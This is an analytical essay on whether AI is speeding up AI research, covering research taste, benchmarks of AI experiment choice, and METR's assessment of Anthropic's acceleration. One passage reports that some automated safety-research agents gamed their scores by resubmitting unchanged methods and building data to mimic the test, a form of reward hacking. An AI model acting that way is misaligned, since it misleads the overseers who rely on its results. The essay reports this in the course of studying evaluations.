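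Nobody can pick an experiment better than the best one available, and the selection example gives one way to think about that limit. If the experiments' values are exponentially distributed, a laboratory would need about 3 × 10²¹ ideas before the best was worth 50 times the average. With the long-tailed distribution, it would need about 3,200, which agents could plausibly produce. So extraordinary taste is believable if a few experiments are extraordinarily valuable, or if a better mind has ideas that wouldn't otherwise be in the pool; otherwise, choosing well soon stops helping.

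### Taste as a stock that goes stale

Oliver Sourbut, who has written about the role of experimentation in AI, raised a more basic objection in a comment on AI Futures Project's announcement of the model. He thinks the modellers treat taste as a general ability, when it is a learned sense of which experiments will be informative. People acquire it by running experiments, watching them, or hearing about them from others. A team therefore builds up taste at a rate that depends on how many experiments it sees and how much it learns from each. That taste also becomes outdated as research moves on to larger models and new methods.

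Suppose a team learns from 100 experiments a year, and a quarter of its accumulated taste goes stale each year. Its taste levels off at 400 experiments' worth, when the yearly loss equals the yearly gain. If research then moves faster and half goes stale each year, the level falls to 200. To get back to 400, the team has to learn from twice as many experiments, which takes more chips, or learn twice as much from each.

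On this account, compute limits both how many experiments a laboratory can run and how fast anyone learns to choose them. This makes the taste-only singularity look less likely, because taste would have to keep improving with a fixed supply of chips, even as faster progress wore down the existing stock of taste. Sourbut allows that an AI could read every textbook and interview every expert, but he regards this as a head start that would not add to the supply of new experience.

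In the AI Futures Model, AI taste depends on effective compute and has no direct link to the number of experiments. AI systems improved while companies were running more and more experiments, so the historical data may already include the effect of experiments on taste, as the model's defenders could argue. If so, the past rate of improvement is a poor guide to the taste-only condition, in which the number of experiments stops growing.

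Copies of an AI can share records, so they could build up the stock faster than a human researcher, who mostly learns from one team's work. With 50 teams like the one above, they would see 5,000 experiments a year instead of 100, and the stock would level off at 10,000 even if half of it went stale each year. This big improvement would happen only once, and further growth would need more experiments or better learning from each. The estimate also assumes that an AI gains as much from reading an experiment's records as a person gains from running it, though people usually learn more by doing research than by reading about it.

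Human taste in experiments would become outdated in the same way. If researchers still chose the experiments but left agents to run them and interpret the results, they would see less and less of the evidence that made them good at choosing.

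## Can AI systems choose experiments as well as people can?

Researchers who let agents choose experiments may lose some of their own taste, and a laboratory gains from handing over the choice only if the agents choose well. In the example with reserved chips and a 12.5-day cycle, the laboratory gained only if the AI's experiments were worth more than 84% as much as those people would have picked. Several groups tried to measure AI judgement in 2026. AI systems did no better than guessing in some of their tests, but in another the best model matched human experts while using less than half the chip time.

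### Predicting which proposals experts prefer

One simple test of judgement is to show a model two research proposals and ask which is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) does this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The model being tested has to predict which of two proposals a researcher preferred.

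At first, when one researcher preferred a proposal, another shared that preference 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues then had pairs of researchers discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. Agreement rose to 68% among revised judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about. The final test also leaves out pairs of proposals whose scores differed by less than two points. It has 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals, and other researchers' scores agree with its labels an estimated 77% of the time.

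Claude Fable 5 was the most accurate of the 19 models, at 60%. The other 18 were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. For 92 pairs, 60% is only just outside the range expected from guessing, so the best of 19 guessers could sometimes do as well. But Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored the proposals one at a time, so luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

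If the preferred proposal were always the better one, the two-idea formula from the previous section (0.5 + p) would give 1.27 units of progress per run for the experts' choices and 1.10 for Fable 5's, so the experts would make about 15% more progress. This is only a rough illustration, because the labels record what a researcher preferred before anyone had run an experiment, and such preferences can mislead. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites work by Si and colleagues in which experts rated AI-written ideas as more novel than human ones, but the AI ideas lost their advantage once researchers carried them out.

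The 77% also comes from pairs that at least one researcher found easy to separate. A laboratory's choice between two decent proposals is closer to the unfiltered pairs, on which experts agreed about half the time. Baig and colleagues traced 17% of the disagreements to one researcher having misread the proposal, and 23% to different expectations about facts that an experiment could settle, such as how well a technique would generalise.

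Some of the models' mistakes look fixable too. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

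Citations are a way to judge research without relying on a small panel. An early test of this kind asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 to predict which of 38 reinforcement learning papers from the start of 2024 had gathered citations fastest. All three did about equally poorly, and longer summaries of the methods hardly helped. But citations also depend on fashion and on how famous a paper's authors are, and a company may never publish its most valuable experiments.

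### Choosing the next step

Anthropic reported a result more favourable to AI, based on its own researchers' work with Claude between January and March 2026. The researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

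This may not contradict *TASTE*, in which every model did worse than people, because Anthropic picked those moments for the researcher's weak choices. It acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong move, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If win rates of 64% and 20% held generally, Claude's next step would be better more than half the time only if researchers chose badly more than two-thirds of the time, and nobody has measured how often they do.

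The two tests also differ in what counts as a good choice. Baig and colleagues' researchers had no results to consult, while Anthropic's judge had access to the session's outcome. A next step is a much smaller decision than a research proposal, and error messages and logs often help guide it. Because the judge was itself a Claude model, it may have favoured suggestions that resembled its own. Its verdicts on the 127 strong moments are some evidence against this, since a judge that simply favoured Claude would have done so there too.

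The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because every model was tested on the same moments. It suggests that models got better at this narrow kind of judgement over about five months, though the human choices they had to beat were weak.

### When a computer keeps the score

Claude looks much stronger on tasks where a computer can score each attempt. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup.

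Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and warns against expecting the same gain in real training. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all had the same task. But people had set the goal and the measure of success, so Claude only had to choose which change to try next.

Anthropic's agents had a similar advantage in the earlier project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, measured progress as the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. According to Anthropic, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

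Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten faults in small language models, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and saw the model's scores on several tests before trying again. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten faults, they also improved the model's performance on a test the agents had never seen.

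For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. On deception, six researchers' methods closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents' best methods closed 85%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The comparison favored the agents, because they could make more than 150 attempts in a single run and keep the best, while each person submitted an idea without seeing any results. Anthropic says the agents' best method for deception performed 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that one person's untested idea closed roughly two-thirds of the gap.

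On average, the agents took six hours to overtake the best human ideas. Each method took half an hour to train, so five agents could have tested at most about 60 methods in that time. Their early ideas were apparently no better than the best human ones, and the agents pulled ahead by testing and revising.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tested whether agents do better when they start from a researcher's idea. In some runs, the agents had to begin with one, though they could abandon it after a fair try. These runs did no better than those in which the agents chose their own starting point, which suggests that people don't need to pick the initial method on problems like these. But people had chosen the ten faults and the tests used for scoring, so the result doesn't show that the agents could work without any human direction.

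An automatic score can also lead agents to try a narrower range of methods and to cheat. Of the methods that agents proposed for correcting a model's tendency to give in to users' mistaken beliefs, 98% used the same published technique. A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of about 1,600 agent records. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by luck, and others built training data to imitate the test.

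### Experts and models with the same chips

In *TasteVal*, every experiment counts against a budget of 40 hours on one H100 chip, so making more attempts can't explain the results. A human expert or an AI model describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Opus 4.8, runs it and reports back. This way, the participants' coding skill doesn't affect the comparison. The benchmark has eight tasks, including selecting training data and fine-tuning models. Its developers recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

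Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At that ratio, a model needs about 17 hours of chip time to match a score that an expert needed the full 40 hours to reach. An attempt cost an average of $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including salary and chips. Opus 4.8 was 0.84 times as efficient as the experts, and GPT-4, from 2023, was 0.03 times as efficient.

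The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so results from models even six months old may understate what AI can now do. Their final scores improved more slowly, doubling relative to the experts' every 14.6 months. Newer models reach an expert's level much sooner, but they don't go correspondingly further beyond it by the end of the budget.

Extra thinking between experiments may save some chip time. The developers made Opus 5.0 keep thinking until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This made it an estimated 1.38 times as efficient but cost 53% more. The interval for the efficiency estimate runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. With the extra thinking, the model often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and set conditions for stopping an experiment early.

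Predicting results well is useful because an experiment with a known outcome isn't worth running. When the developers had models forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments, the models' errors were about halfway between those of a simple rule (assume the next score will equal the last) and the lowest level that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of that gap by about 2030. This skill is improving much more slowly than overall efficiency.

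The experts were also better at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest ones first measured how much scores varied when nothing important had changed, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result.

Neither the models nor the experts had to invent much. An AI reviewer with web access examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found that every component was already in the published literature. The experts' submissions contained no new components either. Most of the more successful model submissions combined existing methods, as did most of the human ones. *TasteVal* therefore shows that a model can now choose experiments very well on a fixed problem with a clear score, but it doesn't test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving.

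### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on leading AI models less structured problems, the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. They completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original papers' authors rejected both results.

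Kirgis and colleagues identified recurring failures, including poor judgement of the standard for publishable research. Kanke also cites the study to argue that agents are weak at judging when they have enough evidence. But two papers are a small sample, and the graders had spent much longer than six days on the questions and may have favoured their own approach. No human team attempted the same questions under the same limits, so the difficulty of the task may explain part of the failure.

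Kanke tested choice more directly by trying every option. Six AI models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments for each paper, working once alone and once as a team of agents. They forecast the outcomes and ranked each set of five before any experiment ran. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, and three AI auditors judged the results.

The auditors and two AI judges of novelty rated 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, so the agents could produce worthwhile ideas. They had more trouble choosing among them. An agent's first choice was the experiment that the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment that the agent had written down first worked almost as well. The agent's ranking did better by three percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15.

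If the experiments' values followed the exponential pattern from the previous section, an agent that picked the best of five experiments 38% of the time, and otherwise picked at random from the other four, would get 1.29 times as much value on average as one that always picked at random. Always picking the best would yield 2.28 times as much, so the agents would achieve less than a quarter of the possible gain over random choice.

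The agents also tended to favour safe experiments, much as the cautious committee in the previous section turns down strange ideas. Of their first choices, 47% met the success threshold the agent had set in advance, compared with 29% of their last choices. The experiment an agent wrote down first was an obvious follow-up to the paper in 61% of cases. However, two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, proposed two-thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper and were not obvious.

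Kanke had no human baseline, so people might have ranked the same experiments no better than the agents did. AI systems also made all the judgements of value, and two of the three auditors were among the models being tested. The agents knew that every experiment would run whatever they chose, which may have given them less reason to rank carefully.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (*IdeaTaste*, 2026) did compare AI choices with human ones, on a much larger scale. They gave AI agents the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with papers that people published between January and August 2026. The AI proposals matched the ideas in those papers 18% as closely as the papers' ideas matched each other. The proposals often involved the tasks and methods that people went on to study, but rarely the same concrete approaches.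 Collecting up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap.

Matching later papers is a doubtful measure of a proposal's quality. Researchers in 2026 could respond to each other's new work, while the agents had only the literature up to 2025. A proposal that nobody pursued might also be a missed opportunity. To check for missed opportunities, Zhong and colleagues had experts review AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals lagged furthest behind in expected success, and those that matched no human paper did worst. This makes it less likely that the unmatched proposals were missed opportunities, although the experts were predicting success rather than observing it.

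### Does cheap checking explain the difference?

The results suggest that AI systems choose experiments well when the results are easy to check and poorly otherwise. Three of the studies included Claude Opus 4.8, so comparing its performance across them gives a rough test of this idea.

| Task | Feedback during the work | Opus 4.8's result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing faults in small models | Scores after each attempt | Best methods beat people's untested ideas |
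| Matching experts on the same chip budget | Scores after each experiment | 0.84 times as efficient as the best expert attempts |
| Predicting experts' preferences | None | No better than guessing |

The same model did well on tasks with a score and badly on tasks without one. But the tasks also differed in length, difficulty and who judged the outcome, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of checking.

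*TasteVal* came closer to isolating it by running four of its tasks without the scoring rule and validation data that models normally use to check their progress. Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The experts also had the score available, so the lower figures are unfair to the models. Still, the best estimate is that losing the score roughly halves a model's efficiency.

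That is a big loss, but Opus 5.0 was still far from helpless. In almost every run the models built a substitute test, and Opus 5.0 often used public data similar to what it predicted the hidden test would contain. They could do this because the task description told them what kind of result to aim for. The agents given unpublished research questions also had to work out what would count as a convincing answer, which may be the harder part.

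Quick checking didn't help much in Kanke's study either. The typical experiment took 12 minutes to implement, but the agents had to rank all five before seeing any results. This suggests that quick checks help mainly by letting an agent try something, look at the result and choose again. The safety agents' results fit this explanation, since they overtook the best human ideas only after hours of trials.

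The models' training may also have favored problems whose answers are easy to check. In their survey of self-improving systems, Chen and colleagues found that training on their own output improves models more when the answers can be checked, as in mathematics and code. If companies rely on such training, their models will have had more useful practice at scored problems than at choosing research questions.

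The weak results on tasks without an automatic score may understate AI judgement, because people have to judge the choices. *TASTE* and *IdeaTaste* both reward a model for agreeing with people, so a model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks wherever the experts were wrong. The same model would get full credit on a task with an automatic score. The two rejected NeurIPS attempts are harder to explain this way, however.

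In a laboratory, some decisions take much longer to check than others. A small trial can return a score within hours, but a frontier-scale experiment occupies chips for weeks, and a team may need a year to learn whether its research question was worthwhile. The tests in which AI did best resemble the small trials. *TasteVal*'s tasks run on one chip, and scoring a result typically takes under ten minutes.

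The closest thing to a test on a frontier model comes from the study of automated safety researchers. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours correcting an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to perfect safety scores, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But each experiment was small. The winning method used only about 2,000 training examples, and Sonnet 5 could try more than 50 solutions. A laboratory choosing among frontier-scale training runs can't try 50 of them, and it can rarely repeat one to check whether the result was luck.

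## Has giving AI more of the work made AI research faster?

People still choose most of the experiments at the leading laboratories, but they have handed much of the remaining work to AI systems. Anthropic has published the most about the effects. The best outside estimate is that its models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had before, while the amount of work Claude does there grew far more.

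The first four figures in the table come from Anthropic and the last two from METR.

| What changed | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Lines of production code traced to Claude | Low single digits before February 2025, over 80% in May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer | Lines per day | 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 |
| Share of research work that Claude leads | Claude's own ratings of tasks in company records | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
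| Output of research staff | Poll of 130 employees in March 2026 | 4 times |
| Productivity of technical workers | Survey in early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Growth in the capabilities of Anthropic's models | Benchmark scores before and after October 2025 | 1.9 times |

### More code and more delegated tasks

Anthropic considers its 80% figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's code and the remaining lines include machine-generated code that nobody typed. If each engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024, 80% does seem low, because the other 20% would still be 1.6 times everything an engineer merged that year.

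The eightfold increase is a poor measure of progress, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the code does work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes made the service more reliable, but they didn't save four years of research, because Anthropic would never have assigned anyone to the job.

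Thomas Kwa, who built METR's timelines model, has used the eightfold figure to estimate how much more productive Anthropic's researchers have become, though others at METR disagree with his conclusion. A reader of Kwa's post pointed out that if half of a researcher's time went on things other than coding, and each piece of code still needs as much of that other work, then even instant coding can only double the amount of code. In the 20-day experiment from earlier, coding took eight of the researcher's 12 days, so the limit would be a factor of three. An eightfold rise means either that people now spend much less time thinking about each line, or that many of the extra lines matter less. Another reader gave an example of the second possibility, a company that tests more product ideas than it used to but finds good ones about as often.

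The R&D Automation Index measures delegation more directly. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into 542 types of work at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how the company did each type of work, and a separate Claude model assigned each type a level on Epoch AI's scale.

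The rise from under 1% to 26% may overstate the underlying change. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that by August more than 90% of the work had reached at least level 3, at which AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. With so much work near the line between levels 3 and 4, a modest improvement could move much of it to level 4 within months. The index also measures who does the work, not how long it takes. A task can move up a level and still take as long as before if that time is spent waiting for a person or a training run.

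Some people extrapolate the index anyway. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The mid-2027 forecast extends a real, though short, trend, but the end-of-year forecast has no trend to extend because fully autonomous work was still at zero in August.

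### What staff say about their own productivity

In its March 2026 poll, Anthropic asked people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with working without AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic finds this plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

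METR's survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, gave the lower range of 1.4 to 2 times. It also relied on people's own estimates, which there are good reasons to distrust. A METR experiment in 2025 found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers less productive. In May 2026, METR criticised an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, as providing little evidence about the level of risk. METR's objections included the small sample, the survey's framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

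Anthropic staff's estimates of how much AI raises their productivity have kept rising. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, in informal Slack polls and interviews, staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5. Respondents may be enthusiasts, and a twelvefold gain on their own tasks need not mean much for the company if those tasks are small. But the same kind of people presumably answered the earlier polls, so the increase is harder to dismiss than the twelvefold figure itself.

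### Did the pace of progress double?

Benchmark scores avoid the problem of self-assessment. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined these scores, including those of unreleased models, along with data on training and about 15 staff interviews. It found that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). From all the evidence, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

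The unreleased internal models continue the steeper line, which makes it less likely that Mythos was a one-off jump. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at public models could argue that it was, and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. An earlier estimate that left out the unreleased models was about 1.7.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives METR's estimate as around 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. METR also warned that its benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, where AI has improved most, and that progress in the baseline years might have been unusually slow. Either would make the acceleration look larger than it was.

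The result surprised some people who take rapid automation seriously. Ryan Greenblatt, who used three imaginary companies to suggest that full automation could bring a tenfold gain or more, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR submitted a report of roughly 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of what METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals, saying the details could show other companies how to go faster. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

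Anthropic had been more guarded in August, when it wrote in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes the private version, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

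The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number. The two organisations may also have been answering slightly different questions. If Anthropic's overall pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI by itself raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate. Anthropic could then be right that AI had not doubled its pace, even if METR was right that the pace had doubled.

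A doubling in the rate of capability growth probably understates how much research sped up, because models also improve when companies train them with more compute. Suppose Anthropic matched public estimates for the industry, with training compute growing about 4.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold each year. If capability growth then rose to 1.9 times its old rate while compute kept growing as before, better algorithms and data would have to account for the whole increase, and progress from them would be about three times as fast. Anthropic's actual figures aren't public.

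### Where the rest of the gain went

Even a threefold speedup is much less than the twelvefold increase in productivity that some staff report. Exaggeration probably explains part of the difference. The rest could have several explanations, which have different implications for whether human choice of experiments slows research.

Some of the work AI does has to wait for people. Anthropic says human code review became a new bottleneck once Claude produced more code. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026), a company study by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, describes human attention as the limit on what agents can produce. By August, agents working directly with staff were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

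Staff have responded by spending more time managing AI. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The same study found that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

The 80% figure doesn't show how many more experiments the company would complete if sessions never had to wait for people. Without the waiting, a session could in principle finish in a fifth of the time. But a person with five sessions open will keep four of them waiting while giving the fifth full attention, and if experiments are keeping the chips busy anyway, the wait doesn't reduce throughput.

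OpenAI's figures are similar. In September 2026, the company announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction to complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. An intervention can be a one-line correction or an afternoon of debugging, so this share is only a rough guide to the time people spent, but it does mean that someone has to be available. OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities, and someone had to define the tasks.

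A shortage of computing power could explain the gap just as well. In the CES formula with equal weights, making research labour 12 times as productive on the same chips multiplies the pace of research by 3.0 if ρ is −0.2, by 2.6 if it is −0.4 and by 1.8 if it is −1. Most of the disputed values of ρ therefore predict a pace roughly two to three times the old one, so a pace in that range doesn't show which value is right. The answer also depends on whether the gain the staff reported is accurate. If their true gain was fourfold, a doubling of pace corresponds to a ρ of 0, where scarce compute puts no ceiling on the pace of research.

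METR looked directly for limits and saw no convincing evidence that algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data would seriously hold back further progress in the next 12 months. This counts against the view that chip supply already limits the pace of research, at least at a company whose supply is growing. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. The four limits in the published finding don't include human attention.

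People were still in charge during this acceleration. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them and that fully autonomous contributions are still minor, though METR saw signs that they will soon matter more. So human choice of experiments did not stop a laboratory from roughly doubling its pace, but nobody has tested whether the pace would have risen more without it.

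### Anthropic's three futures

*When AI builds itself* sets out three ways the trend could go, each with a different limit on the speed of research. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because more compute and data don't produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely, because every capability it can measure has kept improving.

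In the second, AI does most of the development while people set directions and judge results. Anthropic believes it is heading this way and expects each person to direct far more work, so that a company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or more. By Amdahl's law, the bottleneck then shifts to whatever people still do, as has already happened with code review. In the third, AI systems design and build their own successors, and the pace depends entirely on compute and how quickly the systems find ways to use it efficiently.

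Anthropic argues that research would keep accelerating even if Claude never acquired good taste. Ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If people spend nearly all their time setting direction, which is a small share of the work, they can steer many more projects. This is a good argument for a large one-time gain, but for the gain to keep compounding, people would have to keep finding ways to direct more work per hour. The growth of supervision from 10% to 22% of sessions suggests that directing agents creates work of its own. Anthropic also hopes that AI will learn taste as it has learned other skills it was once bad at. Its main evidence for this is the comparison of next steps in research sessions.

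### A test for self-sustaining acceleration

A doubled pace doesn't show that AI progress can keep accelerating by itself. Anthropic was also hiring people and adding chips. Cunningham and colleagues ask what would have to be true for progress to keep getting faster with no growth in such outside inputs. Their condition, which covers every way AI can help with research and not only the taste in the taste-only singularity, multiplies three numbers:

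return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both efficiency and effort have been tripling every year, which makes the return 1. If so, a laboratory has to double its effort each time efficiency doubles to keep improving at the same rate, because improvements get harder to find.

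The last of the three numbers, about 6.5, comes from the relationship between models' training compute and their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It implies that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points.

If each point on the index raises research effort by about 15%, then 4.5 points roughly double it, and progress continues at a steady rate without more people or chips. If the increase per point is larger, each round of improvement comes faster than the last, while if it is smaller, the acceleration fades unless outside inputs keep growing. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this 15% threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

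Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% per point. They start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any benefit to engineers, and end with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They get 9% by spreading the fourfold gain in Anthropic's poll evenly over those 16 points. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by a little under half, but research effort would need to double. The three numbers multiply to about 0.6.

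They think the 9% has been rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. The later staff polls also suggest a rise. If self-reported productivity really doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model, the gain would be above the threshold unless the newer model scored at least four and a half points higher. That comparison treats productivity as equivalent to research effort, which is generous.

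### How much of the calculation is guesswork

The return to research is the easiest number to change. Its value of 1 relies on a 2024 estimate of progress in pretraining alone. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates of progress across all stages of training: 3.5 times and 10 times a year. Growth in research effort is also uncertain, because agents may have increased it a great deal. The table shows how the threshold changes with these assumptions.

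| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 3 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3 times | 10 times | 0.5 | 32% |

The conclusion that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining depends on the growth rates assumed. The estimated gain of 9% is far too small if effort has been growing tenfold a year, but it is already enough if algorithms have been improving that fast.

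The 9% figure is also flawed because it combines a fourfold figure for Mythos Preview with 16 points for Opus 4.8. The fourfold figure is an estimate of people's productivity at their own tasks, and labour is only one part of research. If labour's share of research effort is 0.3, as in the earlier budget example, fourfold productivity raises effort by about half, or less than 3% per index point. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this difference and consider the fourfold figure very likely too high.

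They also suggest estimating the same number by multiplying the share of research spending that goes on inference compute by a measure of how much a more capable model is worth compared with running more copies of the old one. Past estimates put that measure at 0.15 to 0.3, so inference would have to take up at least half of a laboratory's research budget to reach the 15% threshold. No laboratory publishes its share. The two studies behind the 0.15 to 0.3 range used different tasks and older models, so this second method doesn't refute the 9%, but it shows that two reasonable methods can give quite different estimates.

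The value of 6.5 is based on the assumption that a better algorithm helps a model as much as an equal increase in training compute. That assumption fails if many improvements work well only in large models, as Gundlach and others found. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which new algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them. Capabilities would then stop improving once compute stopped growing, however many good ideas AI researchers produced.

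AI may also speed up only part of the work. If training a model has two equally expensive stages and AI makes only one of them 100 times more efficient, the total cost falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, a burst of rapid progress that ends when the unimproved stage accounts for most of the cost. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, which is also where METR's benchmarks are concentrated. Such a spurt could double the pace of progress for a year or two without becoming self-sustaining.

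### Full automation and human review

Forethought's case for a software-driven acceleration concerns a later stage, when AI does all the research labour. At that stage, getting twice as much work out of each chip amounts to doubling the number of AI researchers, so the 15% threshold does not apply. The only remaining condition is a return to research above 1, which Forethought thinks past data may meet.

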